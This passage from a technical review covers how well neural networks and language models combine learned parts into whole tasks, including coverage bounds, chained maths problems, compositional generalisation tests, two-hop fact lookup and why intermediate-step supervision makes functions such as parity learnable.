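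With other proportions the guarantee can disappear. Suppose that 0.5% of the training questions ask when George III died, and that the model always wrongly answers 1830 but gets everything else right. Its accuracy on the parts is 99.5%. Now suppose that every whole task asks when the person who issued some document died, and that this person is always George III. Every task then includes the question the model gets wrong, so it fails every time, although multiplying the accuracies of the two steps would predict 99% success. The coverage factor is at least 1/0.005 = 200, so the guarantee allows a failure rate of 200 × 0.5% = 100%.

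He and colleagues show that this can happen even when training matches the whole tasks perfectly. In their example, the task is to build a list by inserting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T. Training covers each insertion equally often, and the model gets only the last one wrong. If T is 200, its error rate on the parts is again 0.5%, and it never completes the list. So no accuracy below 100% on the parts guarantees success on tasks of every length.

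A model with a high coverage factor can still succeed. If the 0.5% error rate in the George III example were the same for every question, about 99% of whole tasks would succeed. The bound shows only what good scores on the parts can rule out. A developer can get a stronger guarantee by collecting the parts that come up during attempts at whole tasks and checking accuracy on those. This works even if nobody can judge the final results.

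The bound assumes that the model makes errors on a given context at the same rate whether that context appears alone or in the middle of a long problem, which He and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. It also assumes that every context on the way to a correct result appears somewhere in the training on parts.

### Tasks that branch

The second assumption can fail when a task has more than one possible next step. To answer "Who died younger, the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 or the person who issued the Emancipation Proclamation?", a model must identify both people, in either order. It therefore has to choose where to start, a choice that never arises in a training problem with a single operation.

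He and colleagues therefore define a context more broadly, as the set of all operations that are ready to be done, with their inputs. Training on single operations never includes a set of two operations, so the share q(c) of such a set is zero. The coverage factor is then not finite and the bound gives no guarantee, so a model could answer every part perfectly and still fail every whole task.

The model also has to combine results from separate branches. To answer the question, it compares two ages, one of which it may have worked out much earlier. Training on parts can include comparisons of two given ages, but it may rarely include the combinations that separate branches produce. This fits the experiment in which a model that was nearly perfect at summarising and merging pieces of a list failed to build the whole summary. The experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar combinations caused the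 failure, though, because the longer problems also had more steps and required the model to find earlier results in a long text.

### From whole tasks back to parts

If a whole task has a single starting point, its first step is an ordinary part. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final result, the model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails the whole task. For example, a model that fails 3% of whole tasks gets at most 3% of first steps wrong, whether the tasks have 5 steps or 500. For a different mix of parts, the limit on the error rate is multiplied by another coverage factor, the largest ratio of a part's share of that mix to its share of first steps.

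This only partly explains why the models that He and colleagues trained on sequences also did well on single operations. Every question like the one about the proclamation starts by asking who issued a document, so the bound doesn't cover questions about dates of death. The bound is also weak when models often fail whole tasks. If a model fails 60% of them, it could also get up to 60% of first steps wrong. The models probably did better than this because sequences gave them practice at every position, including the first.

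### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

A model may fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do next or because it makes a mistake in doing it. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second cause by supplying both the plan and the facts. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

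All but the smallest models (4 billion parameters) were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, with 32 billion, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate over successive turns, even when the researchers scored each addition separately and ignored errors in the earlier total.

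To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

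Self-conditioning doesn't affect the coverage bound, because the bound concerns only the first mistake. But the decline in accuracy with a correct record breaks the bound's assumption that only the operation and its input matter, since the same kind of addition became harder late in a run.

Larger models completed more turns. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but inserting errors still lowered their accuracy. Thinking before each answer helped with both problems. Qwen3 models trained to think kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation, or because the models worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers.

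Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped somewhat at first, but the checks filled up the context, and thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding older turns helped more than voting among several answers, which helped only a little.

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 when it used thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If errors were independent, 80% success over 2,176 steps would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones can probably do more.

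Length isn't always an obstacle, even for small models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of simple deductions of the form "if A then B". Most had perfect or near-perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and many were still perfect at 128. The weakest small reasoning model fell to 70%.

Working out which steps to chain together can be much harder than following them. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models randomly chosen pairs of equivalent items and asked about equivalences that followed from them. In one comparison, a model that did not reason first got about 4% of questions wrong when one given pair settled the answer, 58% when it took two and 85% when it took three. A reasoning model's error rate stayed below 1% but also rose slightly as the chains got longer.

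### Chains of problems that a model can solve

*R-Horizon* (2025) tests larger parts than looking up a number and adding it. It chains competition mathematics problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem, and a model scores only if it solves every problem in the chain. The last column of the table shows the expected score if the model solved each problem as reliably as it does alone and the errors were independent.

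| Model and problems | One problem | Whole chain | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, five from AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, five from AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, five from AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, sixteen from MATH500 | 93.6% | 0% | 35% |

The formula is nearly right in the third row. In the others, chaining the problems made them much harder than they were alone. Most mistakes were in solving the individual problems, and relatively few in passing an answer to the next one. Some models also stopped before the end. They used more of their reasoning on the early problems, and on more than half of the problems they never went back to earlier ones, so they had little chance of finding earlier mistakes.

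Larger models generally lost less accuracy. Mistakes tended to appear after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and after 8,000 to 10,000 for one with 32 billion. Both models generated reasoning before answering, so such reasoning doesn't remove the problem when each part is difficult.

Training on chains helped. Reinforcement learning on single problems barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's score on pairs of AIME 2024 problems, from 16.4% to 16.7%, while training on pairs raised it to 34.1%. Training on pairs also led to a higher score on single AIME 2024 problems than training on single problems did, 65.4% compared with 57.9%, so practicing the whole task improved performance on its parts. This advantage on single problems did not hold for every kind of chain. Training on chains of four raised accuracy on chains of eight MATH500 problems from 11.8% to 50.6%,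 but average accuracy on single problems across four tests was 73.7%, slightly below the 74.3% reached by training on single problems.

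## What networks learn instead of the composition

A network can answer every training question correctly by storing the answers, such as one year for each document, without learning to combine the parts. Since 2018, researchers have built tests that a network shouldn't be able to pass with stored answers, and networks have often failed them.

### Early tests and *Faith and Fate*

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, pairs simple commands with actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Recurrent networks, the standard language networks of the time, were almost perfect on commands held out at random. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, they got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether networks can translate English sentences into their logical meaning. For example,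 "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the new combinations. *-CFQ* (2020), a scaling study on questions about a database, found that new combinations remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which fine-tuning larger pretrained models on similar tasks brought no improvement or made results worse. But some of the failures came from basic settings, such as how the network represents word positions and when training stops. In 2021, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing such settings.

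The best-known pessimistic result comes from *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested transformers, the networks behind current language models, on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a computation graph, in which every intermediate number is a point with lines from the numbers that produced it. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the last digit 3 and a carry of 6. It also contains 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. Putting the 3 after 34 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of steps, and its width reflects how many numbers the solver must track at once.

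After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps gave the same pattern. Continuing to train long after accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for written steps, did not improve accuracy on larger problems.

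They checked whether the whole calculation behind each intermediate result had appeared in training, and found that this was much more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. They concluded that the model matched familiar pieces of computation graphs instead of applying a general method. This evidence is a correlation, and calculations that appear often may also be easier, for instance because they contain zeros. Stronger evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from training, where 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps.

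Some partial successes also had simple explanations. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues calculated which digits a model could predict from such patterns, and found that models did learn these patterns.

The scores are now out of date. In *Faith and fate*, a shorter account of the work, Dziri (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Examples with written steps raised its three-digit score to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero. A year later, in tests by the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, multiplied nine-digit numbers with fair accuracy. GPT-5's running totals of more than 2,000 numbers,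 described above, also far exceed what *Faith and Fate* would lead one to expect.

Models don't always need to write out the steps at test time either. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on multiplication with all the steps written out, then removed the steps from its training examples a few at a time. By the end it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Ordinary training without the steps got no further than four digits. So a transformer can learn long multiplication, but training it only on questions and answers may not be enough. The model had practised on nine-digit problems, so this result doesn't address the other finding in *Faith and Fate*, that performance collapses on larger problems.

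### Learning the whole after learning the parts

If a network reuses what it has learned, it should need few new examples to learn a task made of familiar parts. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, measured how many it needs. They trained transformers with 150 million parameters from scratch on four tasks together with their subtasks. In one task, the network reads a list of short made-up words and follows a trail in which each word's ending matches the beginning of the next. For example, a word ending in "fq" leads to the word beginning with "fq". At each stop, the network writes down the word immediately to the right of the one it has reached, instead of the reached word itself.

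The subtasks were copying the list, copying it backwards, following the trail and writing the words on it, and following the trail while writing both the words on it and their neighbours. The network learned all four perfectly. The last subtask is almost the whole task, since dropping every other word of its output would give the right answer. Yet the network needed about a million examples of the whole task to learn it, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the subtasks combined. Practising the subtasks brought no significant benefit over training on the whole task alone. The other three tasks, including multiplication, also took more examples than their subtasks combined.

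The subtasks contained the necessary information, since a simple search program that received them as ready-made building blocks learned the trail task from one example. The network probably struggled because it had to leave out some of the words on the trail. When it writes down every word, it can read each one and look for the next match. When it has to leave a word out, it must get from one neighbour to the next by stepping left, finding the match and stepping right, all before it writes anything. In a related experiment, Thomm and colleagues trained a smaller network to produce some of these intermediate results in its middle layers. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network still scored 0% with that many.

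These networks were trained only on the experiment's tasks, so the results provide little evidence about how many examples a pretrained model needs. Ma and Anand's pretrained models began to combine grid operations after a few hundred composed examples. But pretrained models can also fail to combine tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts containing examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with a few examples of the two combined. Adding combined examples improved accuracy on combined questions, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. The models often performed only one of the two tasks, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that task. Rewriting the simple examples as combined ones with a step missing improved the results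 because it showed where each skill belonged.

### New orders that compute old functions

Published results on new combinations range from complete failure to near-perfect success. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trace much of this variation to how researchers choose training and test examples. They trained small transformers to apply a series of functions to strings of letters. They trained direct models on only the final output and step-by-step models on the output of every function. They then tested the models on the same functions in orders that did not appear in training.

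One set of tasks used six random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with another letter. There are 30 ways to apply two different tables in order, and the direct models trained on 24 of them. They learned these perfectly and applied them correctly to new strings, but scored exactly 0% on the other six. The result was the same with three to six tables in a row. Networks with 12 layers instead of three showed a similar pattern, so a lack of layers can't fully explain the failure.

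The network could fit its training data by storing a separate table for each order, which for pairs means 24 × 26 = 624 letter substitutions. A network that applied the six original tables one after the other would need only 156 substitutions and could handle every order. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, but the separate tables contain nothing about a new order.

The same kind of network scored near 100% with an added seventh function that leaves the string unchanged. The six tables and this function can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but the function's position doesn't affect the result. The orders therefore fall into 720 groups of seven, and every order in a group computes the same thing. If a random four-fifths of the orders go into training, almost every test order has an equivalent in the training set, so the network only has to recognise which stored table to use.

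Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two compositions are equivalent, over some set of inputs, if they give the same output for every input in the set. It also arises among ordinary functions, as the second set of tasks shows. Take three of them:

- *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- *Filter* keeps only the vowels.
- *Mode* returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if there is a tie.

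For "banana", filter gives "aaa", mode then gives "a", and sort leaves it unchanged. Applying mode, then sort, then filter also gives "a". The two orders agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. They differ for "tattoo", where the first order gives "o" and the second gives nothing, because mode returns "t" and filter removes it. Sorting can come anywhere without changing the answer. So a network that has learned to find the most frequent vowel from one order can get another order right without carrying out its steps.

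On tasks built from these and three other string functions, direct models did well on random splits, especially with four to six functions in a row. The researchers then varied the share of test compositions that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when none had one, 10.0% when half did and 78.2% when all did. In every setting where equivalents were common, direct models scored 70–100%.

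The result with string functions is less clean than the one with substitution tables. Pruthi and colleagues counted two compositions as equivalent if they agreed on just 1% of inputs, then grouped any that were linked through a chain of such agreements. In at least two of these groups, the compositions tended to end with the same two functions. Removing a group from training may therefore also remove most examples of a particular ending. The experiment with substitution tables avoids this problem because the researchers chose the held-out orders at random.

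#### Where each function appears

Endings matter because networks also depend on module coverage, the extent to which training shows each function in the positions and next to the neighbours that it has in the test. For positions, the researchers measure the gap as

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σₜ P_test(t at j) × ln[P_test(t at j) / P_train(t at j)].

Here k is the number of functions in each composition, and P(t at j) is the share of compositions with function t in position j. If the shares are the same in training and test, D is zero. Suppose sort comes first in 90% of training compositions and filter in 10%, and the test reverses these figures. The first position then adds 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76, to the sum. If a function never came first in training but does in the test, D is infinite. Like He and colleagues' coverage factor, D compares what a test requires with what training supplied,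 but it averages over the mismatches instead of taking the worst one.

Accuracy fell steadily as the gap grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Some of the drop occurred because the biased selection also left fewer distinct compositions in training. With the number of distinct compositions held constant, the effect of the gap was smaller but still significant for the string functions, and almost unchanged for the substitution tables.

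The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new orders of the same length, even with the substitution tables on which direct models scored zero. They became unreliable when the number of functions changed. A function that does nothing filled the unused positions, so in shorter or longer compositions the other functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. Models that represented the distance between two tokens did better than models that represented each token's absolute position.

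Models that wrote out intermediate steps could still take shortcuts. With the string functions, they sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones. With the substitution tables, where no two orders of applying the tables were equivalent, the final answer was right exactly when the intermediate answers were right. A correct final answer is therefore better evidence of correct steps when there is no other way to reach it.

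#### Making the test fair

Pruthi and colleagues argue that a fair test of composition should count a test composition as new only if no training composition computes the same function. A new sequence of names isn't enough, and a loose check for duplicates can give misleading results. When they removed only compositions that agreed on at least 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% on supposedly new compositions. With the 1% threshold, the models scored 4%. A fair test also keeps functions in familiar positions and pairs, unless it is meant to measure the effect of changing them. It tests familiar and unfamiliar lengths separately and leaves training compositions out of the average. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that an earlier study by Ramesh and colleagues found some success for direct models because it mixed these results together. Ma and Anand similarly excluded grid programs that a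 single operation could replace.

The problem also affects tests of larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tests with several differently written solutions to each problem. Accuracy on nine chosen problems rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problems, but only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. The programs differ in many uncontrolled ways, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence between solutions accounts for the whole difference.

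### Two lookups in one pass

Direct models have to combine the parts before they write anything. For each token it writes, a transformer runs a fixed series of layers once, in order, which is called a forward pass. To begin its reply to the proclamation question with "1820", it has to find "George III" in one layer and use that name to find the year in a later one. If the year is stored only in the early layers, those layers have already run by the time the model finds the name, so it can't retrieve the year in that pass.

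*Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang, Yue, Su and Sun, 2024) shows how a network can learn to combine facts, and why it often doesn't. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and on questions that joined two of them. It soon fitted the training data but failed on questions that joined new pairs of facts. After much more training, it eventually answered nearly all of these correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. How quickly this happened depended on the ratio of joined questions to single facts, and adding more data at the same ratio did not speed it up.

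But the network could only join facts that had already appeared in other joined questions. It never learned to join two facts it had seen only on their own. The researchers found that the network's early layers looked up the first fact and its later layers looked up the second. A fact seen only on its own can stay in the early layers, since nothing in training requires a second copy in the later ones. When the researchers made the layers share weights, so that the later layers had access to the same stored facts, the network could begin to join these facts too.

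This would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The facts about Russ's spouse and her birthplace had appeared only separately, and practice with other pairs did not train the model to store these facts where a second lookup could use them. The explanation also fits the better results when one fact came from pretraining, which may have made that fact available to more layers. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

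The second lookup also comes too late in ordinary pretrained models. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly, copied the network's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, and resumed the calculation from there. This gave the model another chance to use the name it had found. For up to 66% of the questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on what the repair could achieve, because the researchers had to check the answers to know which layers worked.

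A developer who wants a model to immediately answer questions that join two facts therefore can't rely on teaching it each fact once. Training also has to use facts as the second step of such questions, and to continue long after the model seems to have finished learning. *Faith and Fate* shows that long training isn't always enough. Its test problems were larger than those in training, so they required more than pairing familiar steps in new ways.

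### When networks do compose

Theorists have tried to work out which training combinations are enough for a network to handle the rest. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) studied pictures of two simple shapes, each with its own position, size, colour and outline. In training, one shape varied freely while the other kept to one or two standard settings, and the test used all combinations. They scored the networks with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations and −0.500 on the full range. A second network, which drew each shape separately and joined them with a fixed overlay rule, scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 on the full range.

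The paper's theorem explains the second network's success. It assumes that the composition rule is known and built into the model, and it requires two things of the training data. Every setting of each component has to appear at least once, a condition called compositional support. The combinations also have to vary enough to reveal what each component contributes. For example, if the shape in front always covers the same part of the one behind, the model can't learn what the hidden part looks like. When both conditions hold, a model that fits the training data perfectly also gets every new combination right. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a model that fits only approximately, but the experiment shows that a good fit can be enough.

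A network that has to discover the components of a task for itself can still fail on new combinations after seeing every component. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six modules, each a set of network weights. Each task blends two modules, and the network sees only the resulting behaviour. Suppose training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. The network has met every module, but it may still fail on 1–6. Training forces modules 1 to 3 to be compatible with each other, and does the same for modules 4 to 6, but it doesn't force the two groups to use the same internal arrangement. Adding the pair 3–4 fixes this. The paper calls this requirement connected support, meaning that a path of shared modules has to link all the training tasks.

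When this condition holds, the number of training tasks needed grows only linearly with the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The guarantee also requires that the learner have no spare capacity. A learner with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for each task and never learn what the tasks share.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that this condition doesn't rule out large neural networks, despite their spare capacity. They trained ordinary networks with no built-in modules on similar blended tasks, with inputs that specified which modules each task used. With enough training tasks, larger networks did better on new combinations, even though they had more room to memorise. With 16 modules blended three at a time, R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and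 1.00. This held whether the researchers described the task directly, in words, through examples or in a deliberately scrambled code.

The two results are compatible. Schug and colleagues' conditions guarantee that every perfect fit to the training data generalises, while Redhardt and colleagues show that training can produce a fit that generalises even without that guarantee. Which fit it produces depends on inductive bias. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially more. If training favours simple solutions, the advantage of the general one therefore grows with the number of modules, but they have not proved that training will reach it.

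Coverage still mattered at every scale. The networks failed when a module was missing from training or when the training tasks fell into disconnected groups. Accuracy also dropped if a few modules were especially rare, but not if a few were especially common. Research on vision and robotics suggests that the variety of combinations matters too. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis et al., 2025) found that this variety, rather than the amount of data, determined whether vision models handled new combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot was trained on a third of all commands made from a small vocabulary. It carried out 85.1% of the other commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The smaller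 vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, 16 instead of 60, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data.

#### Keeping the parts separate

Redhardt and colleagues found that when a network generalised, a simple linear formula could read off from its internal activity which modules a task used. But a network that starts with separate representations of the parts can still fail to combine them correctly. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a network a horizontal and a vertical coordinate as separate inputs and trained it to draw a blurred dot at that point. Training included every value of each coordinate but no dots in the middle of the picture. When asked for one there, the network drew several dots at once, by overlaying training images that shared one of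 the two coordinates. Its later layers had mixed the coordinates together again.

The network succeeded when it was trained on the parts in the form they take in the output. It learned to draw a vertical stripe for each horizontal position and a horizontal stripe for each vertical position. After training on stripes alone, it responded to a new pair of coordinates by drawing both stripes, which made a cross. The stripes were in the right place, but the composition rule was wrong, since the task was to draw only a dot where they meet. Adding a small number of dots to the training data corrected this, even in the region where the network had never seen a dot. The total number of examples needed grew in proportion to the width of the picture, whereas it grew with the cube of the width when training used only dots.

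The task is very simple, but the result resembles those on atomic training described above. The network learned most of what it needed by training on the parts, then learned to combine them from a few composed examples.

### How far the optimistic results reach

The pessimistic reading of this research is that networks match patterns and appear to compose only when a test resembles their training. The optimistic reading is that the failures come from small networks and badly chosen data. Training coverage explains some of the disagreement, since Redhardt and colleagues' large networks also failed when training left out a module. But it doesn't explain why the direct models in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment got nothing right even when training included 24 of the 30 possible pairs, which were connected and covered every table.

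One likely reason is that the tasks combine their parts differently. Redhardt and colleagues blend their modules by addition, so no module needs another's output. In the substitution tasks, the second table needs the first one's output, as the second lookup does in the proclamation question. Most tasks that people want to supervise in parts include such chains. The number of parts may also matter. Six tables give a network few combinations to memorise. A general solution should have a greater advantage with hundreds of tables, but Pruthi and colleagues did not try that many.

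The strongest evidence for optimism about chains comes from models that write down intermediate results. The same small transformers that scored zero when they answered directly were nearly perfect when they had learned to produce each step. Writing out the steps may also help explain why composed labels worked so well for Bash pipelines and routes through grids, where the label for the whole contains the answers to the parts in order. In those tasks, the model writes the steps by giving the answer. If the composed label is only "1820", it omits the intermediate answer, George III, so a model can fit the label without learning to identify him.

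Developers can find out whether a model is combining the parts by testing it on questions that require computing something new, if they know which questions those are. With six string functions, Pruthi and colleagues could compare every pair of compositions on 1,000 inputs. When nobody can judge a task as a whole, there are no reliable outputs to compare, so it is much harder to tell whether a good score on new questions comes from combining the parts or from the questions' similarity to old ones.

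## Why intermediate steps make some functions learnable

Intermediate steps help even more with some functions than they did with the substitution tables. A network trained only on final answers can't learn these functions in any practical amount of time, but it learns them quickly when the training examples include the steps.

This is the best argument for decomposed supervision, but it supports only training on worked solutions. Practising parts in isolation teaches a model how to carry out each step. A worked solution also shows the steps in order and in context, so the model can learn where each step gets its inputs and which later step uses the result.

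### Parity and its running results

The standard example is parity. A string of zeros and ones has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. You can find it by reading from left to right and keeping a running result that starts at 0 and flips at every 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the running results are 1, 1, 0, 1. The last result is the string's parity, which is 1 because the string has three ones.

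Suppose a network is trained to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and sees only strings and final answers. Half of all strings that begin with 1 have an odd number of ones, and so do half of those that begin with 0. The same is true of any other bit, and of any group of bits short of the whole string, so knowing 99 bits out of 100 doesn't help predict the answer. Parity therefore has no rough pattern that a network could find first and then refine, which is how networks usually learn.

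Researchers often study a version in which only some of the bits count and the network has to discover which, because they can calculate how little the final answers help it do so. Training changes each weight according to a gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in that weight. The part of the gradient that depends on the correct answers is their correlation with the weight's effect on the output. Parities over different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated with each other. The squares of one weight's correlations with all the possible parities therefore add up to at most 1.

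If 16 of 32 bits count, there are about 601 million possible sets. The average squared correlation is then at most 1 in 601 million, so a typical correlation is smaller than 1 in 24,000. With 50 of 100 bits, that limit falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The gradient is almost the same whichever bits count, and rounding errors or noise can easily hide the difference. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) showed that this kind of obstacle doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

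The examples contain enough information to identify the right bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, can find those bits from roughly as many examples as there are input bits. It combines individual examples, whereas a gradient averages over them.

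Running results make the problem much easier because each depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit that counts towards the answer. Each result is 1 if those two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network still has to learn which two positions to read, but with 32 inputs and up to 14 earlier results there are at most 1,035 possible pairs. Practising the two-bit rule in isolation wouldn't help the network find the right pair, because isolated examples don't show which positions to read.

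When every bit counts, a transformer doesn't have to discover which bits matter, but it still struggles with long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this difficulty to the fact that flipping any bit flips the answer. They prove that when a transformer computes such a function on long inputs, slightly changing its weights usually changes the function it computes, which makes the right weights hard to find in training. Such weights do exist, since *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity. The paper also proves that a single layer isn't enough.

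Writing out the steps greatly reduces this fragility, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper limit on the error for an idealised training method. The limit grows linearly with the length of the string when the network writes the steps and exponentially when it doesn't. Because this is only an upper limit, exponential growth doesn't prove that training must fail.

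### The sub-task decomposition theorem

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that some tasks are learnable with step labels and unlearnable without them. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no tasks with inputs of d bits. There are tasks for which:

- with a correct label for every step, a simple recurrent network can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of training updates grows only polynomially with d and 1/ε;
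- without labels for the steps, every learning method that runs in polynomial time has an error rate above 1/2 − ε, so it does hardly better than guessing.

The positive result assumes that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with d, and that each step depends on a fixed number of input bits and earlier results. The network must also be wide enough, and every training example needs correct labels for all its steps. The negative result relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. For parity over unknown bits it needs no such assumptions, but it then applies only to gradient descent on the full loss. Other researchers have shown that gradient updates computed on small samples can learn parities efficiently when training begins from a specially chosen starting point.

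Any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time is learnable with supervision on intermediate steps. Such a function can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, and the output of each gate can serve as a step label. This result has limited use because whoever supplies the labels must already have the circuit. The circuit is easy to write for parity, but nobody has one for choosing the best transit system.

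During training, the network is given the correct results of earlier steps (teacher forcing). At test time, it has to use its own results. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct earlier results. With 100 running results and independent errors of 1% each, the final parity is wrong 43% of the time, even though two errors cancel out. Step labels make parity learnable, but the network still has to learn each step very accurately.

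Wies and colleagues also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. The task was to compute the parity of half of the input bits, and the step labels gave the parities of pairs of these bits, then of groups of four, and so on. With 32 bits, the transformer learned the task easily when it had the step labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

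Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits in a single update if it is given the correct intermediate steps during training. But they built the rule for combining two bits into the network, so training only had to find which positions to read. They also proved that the network can learn quickly when it has to continue from its own steps during training, but that proof required extra data that the network could use to check whether each step was sound.

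### How many examples a learner needs

Parity is an extreme case, so theorists have asked how much intermediate steps help in general. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must learn an unknown rule for producing the next token. The rule runs T times, adding one token to the text each time, and the last token is the answer. Each training example shows either the whole chain or only the answer.

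The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on how flexible the class of possible rules is. For yes-or-no outputs, the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that learning from final answers alone can require a number of examples proportional to d × T, where T is the number of steps in the chain, while about d × log T examples are enough if they show every step.

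Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then showed that when training uses whole chains, the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the chain length T, although their bound can be much larger in other ways. They also found that when training uses only final answers, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between none and linear, depending on the class of rules. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave the best possible bound for whole chains. Apart from a constant factor, learning to produce a long chain takes no more examples than learning to produce one token.

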